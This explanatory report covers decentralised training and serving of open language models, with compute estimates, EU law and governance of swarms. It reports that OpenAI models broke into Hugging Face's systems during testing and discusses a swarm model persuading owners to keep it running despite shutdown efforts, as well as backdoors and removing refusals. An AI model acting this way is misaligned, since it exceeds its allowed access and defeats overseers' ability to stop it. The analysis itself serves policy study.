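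### Renting out an idle PC

Several companies now offer to pay owners of gaming PCs in ordinary money. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* described two in September 2026. Far Labs, in Abu Dhabi, was about to launch a service that splits a model between several machines, much as Petals does. Evolving Edge, in Austin, was publicly testing one that distributes jobs with Ray, software that data centres also use. Both services run small open models and isolate customers' work from the owner's files. Salad, an older company in Utah, lists more than 60,000 consumer GPUs active each day, so paying owners can attract many machines.

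It is less clear that the owners will earn much. According to Europa Press' *El 'Airbnb' de la inferencia* (2026), Far Labs estimates an income of $4.41 a month, up to 233 per cent above the cost of electricity. Tom's Hardware describes the pay as close to the minimum wage, but $4.41 is less than the US federal minimum of $7.25 for a single hour. One explanation is that $4.41 is a daily figure misreported as monthly. At that margin, it implies about $1.32 of electricity, enough to run a 450-watt RTX 4090 for about 15 hours. That is a plausible amount of idle time for a day, but very little for a month. Both outlets treat the companies' figures as unproven until the services operate at scale.

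Prices on the existing rental market provide an independent check. In May 2026 the cheapest RTX 3090 on vast.ai rented for $0.16 an hour and used about $0.07 of electricity an hour. Before the Pearl boom, only about 57 per cent of the cheaper GPUs were rented at any time. At that rate, an owner would make about five cents per hour of availability, or $37 a month for a machine that is always on, before wear, the rest of the PC's electricity and the marketplace's fee. This estimate is generous, because Pearl had already pushed rents up by May 2026. Where electricity costs $0.40 per kWh, the profit falls to about one cent per hour of availability.

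## Scale and access compared with data centres

The total number of arithmetic operations puts all training runs on one scale, whatever machines they used. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter and token. In the forward pass, a GPU does one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations. For Covenant-72B:

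- 6 × 72 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

| Model | Where it trained | Parameters × tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Internet | 8.6 billion × 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Internet | 10 billion × 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Internet | 72 billion × 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | Data centre | 70 billion × 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ |
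| Llama 3 405B (2024) | Data centre | 405 billion × 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Data centre | not public | about 9.4 × 10²⁶ |

The rule leaves out attention between tokens. The omission matters most for Pluralis-8B, which trained on long texts. Counting attention raises its total to about 3 × 10²².

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database, which Our World in Data charts. The estimate is about 2,000 times the total for Covenant-72B and more than 30,000 times that for Pluralis-8B. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Covenant-72B was trained on about 195 GPUs at a time.

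Such estimates are rough because the leading companies seldom publish the details. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI gives its most speculative figures a margin of a factor of 31 in either direction. Even if GPT-6 Astra used only 1/31 of the estimated operations, that would still be over 60 times as many as Covenant-72B used.

Not every leading model is that large. In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. In a discussion of the statement on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest Claude models could still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". A model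 trained with 10²⁶ operations would have used about 200 times as much computation as Covenant-72B.

The better algorithms McCandlish refers to will help swarms only if they become public. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and most of that advantage is presumably secret. The methods that swarms use to save bandwidth seem to reduce quality less than the shortage of computing does. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about the same on Epoch's capabilities index as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a data-centre model from around the same time that took a similar number of operations to train.

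### Are the internet runs catching up?

Epoch AI's December 2025 study found that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year, while frontier runs grew about fivefold a year. It estimated that frontier runs were still about 1,000 times larger and that internet runs would take five and a half years to catch up if both trends held. It did not expect them to catch up this decade.

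The 2026 runs have fallen well short of the trend. The largest earlier runs in the study took between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, so another year of twentyfold growth would have meant a run of about 10²⁵. Covenant-72B, which was already under way when the study appeared, is within the old range, and Pluralis-8B is below it. Growth at the frontier slowed too. Epoch AI had previously listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and GPT-6 Astra took less than twice that. With a gap of 2,000 and the original growth rates, the wait is

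log 2,000 / log 4 ≈ 5.5 years

which is as long as it was a year earlier. Only a handful of projects train over the internet, so a single large run could change the picture. For now, though, the figures contradict Brukhman (2026), in *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, who describes a decentralised network that trains "frontier-scale models" and is closing the gap faster than the United States or China.

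Bandwidth probably did not limit the 2026 runs. Epoch AI calculated that heavier compression would allow a model eight times the size of INTELLECT-1. A larger model should also train on proportionately more text, so the total computing could grow 64-fold. Sending updates while the GPUs keep working could multiply that by four, to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Covenant-72B was seven times INTELLECT-1's size, but it trained on almost the same amount of text, and its organisers had to adjust the schedule because too few contributors joined.

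Epoch AI expects the supply of machines to set the limit. It estimates that Folding@home at its peak could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Bitcoin mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI concludes that swarms have room for 50 to 5,000 times more computing per run, enough for three to six more years of growth at the current rate.

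The range of three to six years assumes that the ceiling itself rises about fivefold each year as chips improve and more are made. With a fixed ceiling, growth of 20 times a year would produce a 50-fold increase in 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase in 2.8. The Folding@home figure may also be too high. Epoch AI uses a peak of 2.43 exaFLOPS, while Zimmerman and colleagues reported 1.01, which would roughly halve the result.

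The starting point may also be too high. Epoch AI estimated that the network behind Covenant-72B ran at an effective 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 1/300 of a frontier data centre's speed. But the run's published batch sizes and round times imply that it lasted about 80 days, which works out at only 7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The higher figure is close to the rated peak of 195 B200s, so it is probably the hardware's theoretical speed. Measured by work done, the network was roughly 4,000 times slower than the data centre.

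### The computing power in home PCs

Supporters of volunteer computing often argue that home PCs together hold more computing power than the leading laboratories. Epoch AI puts the combined computing power of the world's AI chips in late 2025 at about 15.7 million H100s. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, it estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of this supply at the end of that year, equivalent to about 1.6 to 2.4 million H100s. The five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the supply, or under about 7.9 million.

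Estimating the computing power of home PCs takes more guesswork. The figures here assume that 100 million of them have a gaming GPU, 5 million with an RTX 4090 and the rest with an RTX 3060. For 16-bit arithmetic, an RTX 4090 is rated at about a third of an H100 and an RTX 3060 at about a twentieth. The table shows how much of that power a training swarm like Agora could use.

| Condition | Assumption | H100 equivalents left |
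|---|---|---|
| All gaming PCs | 100 million | 6.4 million |
| Enough GPU memory (24 GB) | only the RTX 4090s | 1.7 million |
| On, and not in use by the owner | 8 hours a day | 560,000 |
| Fast enough connection | half of homes | 280,000 |
| Efficiency compared with a data centre | 63%, as in Pluralis-8B | 175,000 |
| Owner agrees to join | 1 in 100 | 1,750 |

The claim in the first row is true of any single laboratory, but the comparison with all five together is roughly even. In the last row, home PCs have about a thousandth of OpenAI's computing power.

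Recruitment makes the biggest difference, removing 99 per cent of the remaining power. Even assuming that 1 per cent of owners take part is generous, because that would be a million machines, about as many as Folding@home attracted during a pandemic. The other four conditions together divide the total by about 37, leaving 175,000 equivalents. That alone is enough to refute the claim, because the largest single data centre in Epoch AI's study had about 300,000. Better software could relax some of these conditions. Petals accepts cards with 8 GB, and a training system that did the same would have almost four times as much power available.

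The connection estimate may be optimistic, because Epoch AI gives 60 Mbit/s as a typical home upload speed, which is slow enough to make averaging less reliable in Agora's tests. The number of PCs is the least certain figure, but doubling it would only double the result. The claim also becomes weaker over time. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's AI chip capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, whereas most people keep a gaming PC for several years.

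A swarm of 1,750 H100 equivalents would still be useful. It could do about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days at the 30 per cent utilisation that Epoch AI assumes for data centres. That is almost ten times the number used to train Covenant-72B and an eighth of the number used to train Llama 3 405B.

Idle chips outside homes are a more promising source. If the five largest developers use less than half of the world's AI chips, then other companies, cloud providers and universities have at least 7.8 million H100 equivalents. One per cent of those would be 78,000, about 45 times the home estimate, and these chips already have the necessary memory and connections. The contributors to Covenant-72B and many of those to Pluralis-8B used such hardware.

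Universities would gain the most from pooling such machines, but Luo and colleagues describe obstacles that have little to do with bandwidth. An optimizer built for one version of NVIDIA's software may fail on an older one, and a cluster that serves dozens of research groups can't upgrade just for one project.

### Using and studying a large model

For someone who only wants answers, a commercial service is better than a public swarm in almost every respect. It is faster, costs less per token and offers newer models. Petals advertises up to six tokens a second for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and up to four for Falcon 180B. The best result for Llama 2 in Borzunov and colleagues' comparison was 2.29 tokens a second, on three modest T4 GPUs. The advertised speeds presumably need better GPUs and short distances between machines.

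Petals gives researchers more access than most commercial services, because a client can read the activations between blocks, change them and send them along a path it chooses through the model. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a model represents a statement as true before it answers can run a few thousand true and false statements through the first 40 blocks, collect the activations, and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. To test whether the model uses that information, the researcher can then change the activations in the direction the classifier found and run the remaining blocks. Most commercial services allow neither step, because they return only text and perhaps the probabilities of a few tokens.

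The swarm supplies only the memory for these experiments, which are possible because the model's weights are open. Anyone who can fit the model on their own machines can do the same and more, including changing the parameters, which users of a shared swarm cannot do. Others can rent GPUs. Eight A100s, enough to hold BLOOM at one byte per parameter, would have cost about $9 an hour at the median price of May 2026, or $36 for four hours. Petals is therefore most useful to people who cannot afford this, such as students, or who need occasional access over many months. Their experiments must also tolerate some noise in the activations, because servers round slightly differently.

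Luo and colleagues argue that the concentration of computing also limits outsiders' ability to review and replicate the most capable models. The open runs are easier to review and replicate. Lidin and colleagues released Covenant-72B's intermediate and final checkpoints, so researchers can study how its abilities develop during training. But the findings apply to a model comparable to those of 2023, and it is uncertain how many carry over to models trained with a thousand times as much computing.

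### Who decides what to train

Contributors to the open runs supplied computing power but had no formal say in the model. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues chose the architecture, the tokenizer and the text, almost all of which came from DCLM, a public collection of web pages. They also set the final phase's mixture at about 27 per cent instructions, 20 per cent synthetic web text, 15 per cent code and 13 per cent mathematics, with the rest repeated from the main phase. When training stalled, they decided how to change the learning rate.

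Contributors to the run could not easily choose their own training data, because Gauntlet scored them on the text they had been assigned. Anyone who trained on other text would have scored lower and earned less. Pluralis likewise chose the design of Pluralis-8B and its training data, a collection of educational web pages called FineWeb-Edu.

There are good reasons not to let individual contributors choose the architecture or the data. A model needs one architecture, and a contributor who can choose the data can also poison it. A vote on the data before a run would avoid both problems, but neither run held a vote. Contributors could only decline to join, or leave. That gave them some influence, because both runs needed a steady supply of machines, but one contributor leaving matters little when the queue of applicants is as long as it was for Pluralis-8B.

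People who did not take part may have gained as much influence over the result as those who did. Covenant-72B's licence lets anyone fine-tune the model for a language or purpose that its makers ignored. Agora's public code also lets a group start its own run with its own data, if it can recruit the machines. sahajBERT is the closest example of a community training the model it wanted, though on a tiny scale.

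Compared with a company's model, the open runs therefore offer more transparency and more freedom afterwards, and only slightly more control during training.

### The state of Petals and its successors

The public Petals project appears to be largely dormant. The newest version on PyPI, the main index of Python software, is 2.2.0.post1. Its page has no readable date, but it mentions Falcon 180B, which came out in September 2023, so the release is no older than that. The last recorded change to the code was in September 2024. The models on the page, which are Llama 2, Falcon, BLOOM and derivatives such as Stable Beluga 2, all date from 2022 or 2023.

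The page gives no number of servers. It directs users to a live monitor of available models, which anyone planning to rely on the public swarm has to check first. Three 16 GB cards can hold Llama 2, so a few volunteers would be enough to keep a model running, but the swarm would no longer hold the whole model as soon as one of them left.

The software can still be used without the public swarm. It runs on Linux, Windows and Apple computers, with NVIDIA or AMD cards, and the project has guides for starting a private swarm and adding other models. Anyone who does so should apply the fix that oldcpple published for failed servers.

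Petals' ideas have spread more widely than its network, and appear in BloomBee, Parallax, Agora and the service that Far Labs plans to sell. The published tests of BloomBee and Parallax used a few machines under the researchers' control, so neither has yet replaced Petals as a network that strangers can join.

### Smaller models at home

The main alternative to a swarm is to run an open model on one's own computer. A machine that holds the whole model must read all the parameters it uses from memory for each token, so

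tokens per second ≤ memory speed / size of the model

An RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 GB a second from its memory. A 30-billion-parameter model is 15 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and generating each token requires reading all of it, so the limit is about 67 tokens a second. Even half that speed is far faster than people read. Petals ran BLOOM at less than one token a second over real connections. Running a model locally also keeps the prompt on the user's own computer.

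Some home computers can now hold models that once needed a swarm. NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer that costs several thousand dollars, has 128 GB of memory with a bandwidth of about 273 GB a second. It could hold all of BLOOM, which takes up 88 GB at 4 bits, and generate up to three tokens a second.

In September 2026, NVIDIA released the Personal AI Router (PAIR), free software that links gaming PCs, DGX Sparks and Macs on a home network and works with popular programs for running local models. In TechSpot's *Nvidia's PAIR software turns idle home computers into a local AI cluster* (2026), an NVIDIA product manager describes an ideal family whose five computers together offer about 165 teraFLOPS, most of it idle. PAIR distributes requests among the machines. TechSpot does not describe it as splitting one model between them, so the largest model a family can run probably still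 depends on the memory of its best computer. PAIR helps when several people or programs need answers at once, while Petals lets people run a model too large for any one of their computers.

Most private users therefore do not need a public swarm. They can run a good smaller model quickly and privately, and pay a commercial service for the occasional question that needs a larger one. Owners of powerful PCs, whom a swarm needs as volunteers, have the least need for it.

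The strongest case for a swarm is running very large open models. DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters and takes up about 336 GB at 4 bits. A family with ordinary gaming PCs cannot hold it, but 16 volunteers with 24 GB cards could. They would gain little speed, because at the 70 to 80 milliseconds per server measured for Petals, the network alone would take about 1.2 seconds per token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so a single machine with enough memory reads only the chosen experts for each token, while the swarm still needs a round trip to every server.

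Sixteen friends might accept that speed to keep access to a model that commercial services have withdrawn or their government blocks. Researchers who need the model's activations might accept it too. A private swarm of people who know each other would suit both groups better than a public one. On a fast local network, such as a university's, most of the delay would disappear.

Running models at home does not replace swarms for training. Every model a household runs came from an organisation that could afford to train it and chose to release it, and most of these organisations used data centres. If they stopped releasing new models, people could keep the old ones but would have to train any successors themselves. Covenant-72B suggests that volunteers and paid contributors could then produce a model at about the level of Llama 2.

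## Safety and oversight compared with centralised training

If people can train a model together without a large organisation, they can also train one without the oversight that governments exercise through such organisations. Researchers in AI governance have argued since 2024 about how much this matters. The case for concern has six steps:

1. The most capable models take so much computing that companies train them in a few very large data centres.
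2. Governments can find those data centres and control the supply of chips to them.
3. Each data centre has an operator that can test a model before release, watch how people use it, and withdraw it if it proves harmful.
4. A swarm spreads its chips among many owners and places, so it has no large site for anyone to find.
5. A swarm may also have no operator whom a government could hold to account.
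6. If swarms could train highly capable models, governments would therefore lose their main means of control.

Supporters and critics of swarms largely agree that computing power gives governments this control. Toth and Oprisa, who want large models trained on home computers, write that computing is a powerful means of control because it is easy to detect, measure and deny to people, and because few companies supply the chips. They welcome decentralised training because it directly attacks that bottleneck.

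Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe the same change as a risk, but they distinguish two situations. In distributed training, one company connects several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, and remains accountable for the training. In decentralised training, a community supplies the machines and no central body coordinates them. They take no position on whether decentralised training is good or bad. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the leading ones and society develops good defences.

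The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development, is more worried. Its paper *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that regulations must be able to detect and prevent unauthorised distributed runs. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the visibility of frontier training "could erode within a decade" if distributed training keeps growing. The same paper reports the view of a sceptic, Mueller, that AI computing is ordinary distributed computing and that governing it would require unrealistic control over all such infrastructure.

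*Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) found that decentralised methods played no significant role in AI at the time. It gave the example of Akash, a marketplace for computing power that offered only 85 A100 GPUs. But Dean Ball already suspected that training across several data centres would undermine rules based on the amount of computing. He wrote this in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on large models.

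### How visible the open runs were

Tracking data centres that draw several gigawatts is currently straightforward, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. The 2026 swarms had no such site, but their organisers published more about the training than most companies do. Pluralis' dashboard showed the loss, the model's benchmark scores, the number and geographic spread of the machines, and live measurements from each machine. A monitoring program also saved regular snapshots of the swarm, so Pluralis could work out which machines had taken part and when. Covenant-72B ran on a public blockchain, and its contributors uploaded their work to storage that every participant could locate.

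Open training runs can hardly avoid being visible to regulators, because they have to recruit strangers. A regulator can read the public invitation and even join the run. The public records identify machines better than people, so a regulator who wanted the owners' names would have to ask the organiser.

Some of the hardware is also easy to trace. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify an international agreement recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because many data centres do not train AI and few companies make the chips. Such a scheme would have covered the B200s used to train Covenant-72B, but only some of the hardware used for Pluralis-8B, where 55 per cent of contributors' machines had gaming cards. Extending it to gaming cards would be much more intrusive, because it would mean registering a product that millions of people buy.

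The worry about secret training therefore applies to closed groups that borrow swarm methods, not to swarms that anyone can join. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that such a group would be "highly unlikely" to keep its work secret. That conclusion assumes an international agreement with strong detection powers, and no such agreement exists. MIRI also has an interest in showing that the agreement it proposes would work. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* is more cautious and lists possible weaknesses for each of its ten detection methods. Some of these methods need little or no cooperation from the suspected country, while others need its permission or special rules for advanced chips.

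### How large a run has to be to matter

Laws and proposals set very different limits on the total number of operations. The table compares these limits with the operations used in the two large runs of 2026. The figure for Pluralis-8B, 3.08 × 10²², is Pluralis' own measurement.

| Limit | Operations | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | 10²³ | 4.8 times the limit | about a third |
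| MIRI's proposed ban on pre-training | 10²⁴ | about half | 3% |
| EU: presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | about 5% | 0.3% |
| California's SB 53 (2025): frontier model | 10²⁶ | about 0.5% | 0.03% |

Neither run came near the amount of training compute that legislators in the EU and California treat as especially risky, but Covenant-72B used about half the amount at which MIRI would prohibit a run.

The lenient standards fit the evidence better for now. Covenant-72B performs about as well as a data-centre model from 2023, and anyone can download much better models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralised AI by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do. By that measure, the 2026 runs added almost no risk, because someone looking for a capable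 model to misuse would not choose either model.

This could change if companies stopped releasing strong open models, because swarm-trained models would then matter more, as Kryś and colleagues point out. It could also change if swarms grew. Epoch AI estimates that existing methods could support a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024), who works at Pluralis, concludes that a swarm with the right payments could assemble far more computing than any company. Long notes that Bitcoin mining drew 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, while the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw 0.24 gigawatts. If Long is right, this potential scale is both Long's main argument for swarms and the strongest reason to worry about them. But Bitcoin pays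 its miners automatically for every block, whereas nobody has yet shown that a trained model can earn enough to pay for a frontier-scale run.

The number of operations is also an imperfect measure of danger. A swarm can start from a strong open model and improve it, as the organisers of INTELLECT-2 did, and Kryś and colleagues consider this later stage of training well suited to slow links. The number of operations the swarm performs is then a poor guide to how capable the resulting model is. The first evidence is not alarming, since INTELLECT-2 seems to have performed worse than its starting model, though the cause is unclear.

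The limits also become outdated. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were about to pass 10²⁵ operations and that the European Commission had not committed to changing the limit. Article 51 of the AI Act (ai-act-law.eu) obliges the Commission to adjust it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Raising it would put the swarms of 2026 even further below the level at which the strictest rules apply.

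### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act bases its thresholds on the number of operations used to train a model, wherever they take place, so spreading a run over many owners' computers does not exempt it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider's duties begin with pre-training. Above 10²⁵ operations, the provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate and reduce the model's risks, secure it against intruders and report serious incidents.

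Covenant-72B is over the lower limit and can generate language, so it should count as a general-purpose model if its provider offers it in the EU. Its Apache licence allows free use, modification and redistribution, which exempts the provider from supplying technical documentation to regulators and to companies that build on the model. The provider must still publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. A model loses the exemption if users have to pay for it. Covenant-72B's contributors received tokens for training it, but users pay nothing, so the exemption probably holds.

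Pluralis-8B falls below the lower limit of 10²³ operations. Even if Pluralis had completed its planned schedule of 1.3 trillion tokens, the total would have been about 8 × 10²². The overview suggests that a model with about a billion parameters would typically reach the limit on a substantial data set, but at six operations per parameter and token, this would take about 17 trillion tokens, more than Meta used for Llama 3.

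The provider must carry out these duties. When several parties develop a model together, the guidelines normally treat the coordinator or the consortium as the provider, depending on the facts. The law firm Freshfields reads them the same way. Covenant AI coordinated its run, chose the data and released the model, so it would most likely be the provider. The contributors resemble suppliers of computing power. Anyone who modifies the model becomes the provider of the new version if they use more than a third of the original computing, a threshold of about 1.6 × 10²³ operations for Covenant-72B. Covenant AI's training of the chat version used about 1 per cent as much computing as the main run.

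The rule is harder to apply to a swarm without a coordinator, whose machines may change every hour, than to a consortium, which normally has members and contracts. Neither 2026 run raised this problem. Proposals to withhold a model's weights raise another problem, since such a model could not qualify as open source. Keeping the model inside the swarm might not avoid the law either. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that their developers never release.

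Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers work on a provider that can be located and has something to lose. A €15 million fine would threaten the existence of a start-up such as Pluralis, which had raised only $7.6 million by mid-2025, but would have little effect on a swarm with no legal owner.

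Oversight of large companies also has limits. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Having a known operator makes oversight possible, but regulators still depend heavily on what that operator tells them.

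### Who could stop a run

Each of the two 2026 runs had a company that could have stopped it. Pluralis controlled admission to Pluralis-8B and owned every machine in its first and last stages, so it could have ended the run by switching those machines off. Covenant AI prepared and hosted the training data for Covenant-72B and could have halted the run by withdrawing the data. But each Covenant-72B contributor held the complete model, and anyone with enough GPUs could have continued training the latest version on other data.

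A company can test a finished model for months before anyone outside has it. In a data-parallel swarm, every contributor holds the complete model, so strangers receive each new version as soon as it exists and the organiser cannot test it first. This would matter a great deal if the model turned out to have dangerous abilities. Not every swarm has this problem. A contributor to Pluralis-8B, for example, held only one stage and could not run the model alone.

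Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralised, and this was still true after the 2026 runs. Pluralis intends to build one, and Avraham and colleagues say their general goal is a protocol that "can function with no central orchestration".

Long calls the difficulty of shutting down such a system the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the most serious long-term risk of the approach. A few people can cut the power to a data centre, but a swarm keeps running its model as long as enough machines stay online. Their owners may refuse to leave because the model earns them money, and a model that could influence people might persuade more of them to join. Long notes that outsiders could still spoil a dangerous training run by submitting bad work, but only while the swarm's checks are imperfect, so better protection against sabotage would also remove this way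 of stopping the run.

A split model stops working as soon as no machine holds one of its stages. Long therefore overstates the difficulty of shutting one down by writing that all participants would have to withdraw within a short time. If outsiders do not have the complete weights, they cannot replace the missing stage, and the model may be gone for good unless a contributor kept a copy of that stage. With an open model, anyone who has a complete copy can start a new swarm. Withholding the weights could thus make a swarm easier to shut down permanently, though authorities would still have to reach the owners of every replica of a stage, possibly in many countries.

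### Once people use the model

Safety concerns apply to using a model as well as training it, because a model does harm when people use it. The table compares four ways of offering a model, the last of which nobody yet operates at scale.

| | Company's service | Downloaded open model | Swarm serving an open model, such as Petals | Proposed swarm with withheld weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can notice misuse | The company, which sees every prompt | Only the user | Each server's owner, for the sessions it handles | The same, unless a gatekeeper sees all requests |
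| Refusing harmful requests | The model's training and the company's filters | The model's training, which the user can undo | The same as for a downloaded model | The model's training, which users cannot undo alone |
| Withdrawing a faulty model | Immediate, for everyone | Impossible | Volunteers can leave, but others can start again | Possible if enough contributors agree |
| Who answers for harm | The company | The user, and perhaps the developer | Unclear, with many people involved | Perhaps the coordinator, if there is one |

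If researchers discover a question that makes a model give dangerous instructions, a company can add a filter the same day, search its records for people who asked the question and close their accounts. In Petals, no one has complete records, and a filter on the servers would be easy to avoid because the client chooses the tokens. The volunteers could stop serving the model, but its weights would remain on the internet.

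Most of these weaknesses come from open weights. A person who downloads a model can remove its refusals by training it further and use it with nobody watching. Petals adds little to this freedom and exposes prompts to strangers, so someone with harmful plans and a powerful computer has good reason to avoid it.

Distribution gives people without powerful computers access to large models. Kryś and colleagues point out that running large open models at scale still takes specialised machines, mostly in data centres, where governments can intervene. A swarm without an operator might weaken this remaining point of control. Petals is too slow to seriously threaten it, having reached at most about six tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model, but a faster successor could.

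Technical monitoring also becomes harder. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that methods for having chips certify what they are computing work less well when a model runs on untrusted machines. Open weights make the problem worse. As a fallback, the paper proposes rules built into the chips themselves, which would require changing future products and would do little about the gaming cards people already own.

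Liability is less settled than monitoring. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That exclusion would probably cover volunteers who serve an open model, but not a swarm that sells access. In either case, a victim would struggle to prove who caused the harm, because a reply may pass through a dozen servers that each compute only part of it. The person who asked for the harmful text and acted on it would remain responsible, as with any other tool.

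### The case for spreading control

The opposing argument is that centralised training makes the concentration of power worse. If only a few companies and countries can afford the largest models, they gain economic and political power over everyone else. Long gives the example of an AI tutor. A pupil who asks it whether oligopolies (markets dominated by a few companies) are bad gets an answer that one company has shaped, and millions of other pupils get the same answer. School books are biased too, but they come from many publishers. Smaller countries would depend on models designed elsewhere and rules made by other governments. A swarm would let their citizens contribute computing and share in the decisions.

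Long also argues that swarms would ease the competitive pressure that leads companies to cut corners on safety for fear of falling behind. If pooled computing exceeded what any one company owned, companies would gain more by cooperating than by competing. Kryś and colleagues add that swarms could train on private data, such as recordings from cars, without the data leaving its owners' machines. The resulting models might suit local needs better, and countries could work together without sending data across borders.

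These are serious benefits, but the runs of 2026 offer little evidence of them because contributors had no formal say in the design or the data. Long acknowledges that paying people in proportion to the computing they contribute would also give the most influence to whoever owns the most GPUs. The race argument depends on swarms overtaking companies, but companies can use the same methods on better hardware.

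Other approaches can also reduce concentration. For *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, Vance-Law and Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center (2026) interviewed 36 people who build or study alternatives to the dominant companies. They found working systems at every level except chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training, and concluded that the alternatives do not need to match the frontier. Mozilla describes a Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. A public project like this spreads control but still has an operator who can test the model and answer for it. But it needs a government willing to pay, and people whose own government is the problem cannot rely on that.

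For those people, resilience is the strongest argument. A company can close an account, raise its prices or withdraw a model, and a government can order it to do so. A swarm with members in many countries is much harder to shut down. The same resilience creates the No-Off Problem, and how to weigh the two depends on the model. Guaranteed access to a model at the level of Llama 2 does society very little harm, but the ability to withdraw a model would matter far more if it could help someone attack a power grid.

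### How withheld weights weaken outside scrutiny

Openness is the other main safety argument for swarms, and the 2026 runs offer some evidence for it. Mozilla examined 16 notable open models and found that none came with the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Covenant AI named its main data collection, and the intermediate checkpoints from Lidin and colleagues let outsiders look for when in training a harmful ability appeared and test whether a change in the data caused it. Pluralis published its code, its data source and a live record of the run.

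Long goes further and claims that public data and algorithms remove the whole risk of hidden, dangerous behaviour in a model. That is too strong, because contributors may not follow the published recipe. In Ersoy and colleagues' backdoor experiment, one participant planted hidden behaviour during fine-tuning. Finding such behaviour requires examining the finished model.

Pluralis' plan to withhold weights would make this examination much harder. Researchers could still ask the model questions, but without special access they could not read its activations, search it for planted behaviour or train it further to find abilities that its refusals conceal. They would know more about how it was trained than they do for a typical company's model, but would have about the same access to its internals. They could in principle repeat the run from the published recipe, at the full cost of training.

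Withholding the weights has a safety benefit, because nobody could remove the model's refusals on their own computer. Long expects the contributors to decide together on any changes. The benefit depends on a method of protecting the weights that has so far worked only in simulations, and on contributors voting for safety even when a less safe model might earn them more.

A swarm could restore some of the scrutiny by giving independent testers access to the complete model. Someone would then have to decide who qualifies as a tester, keep the weights from leaking and act on what the testers found. A company or public institute could do this, but the swarm would then have a central operator.
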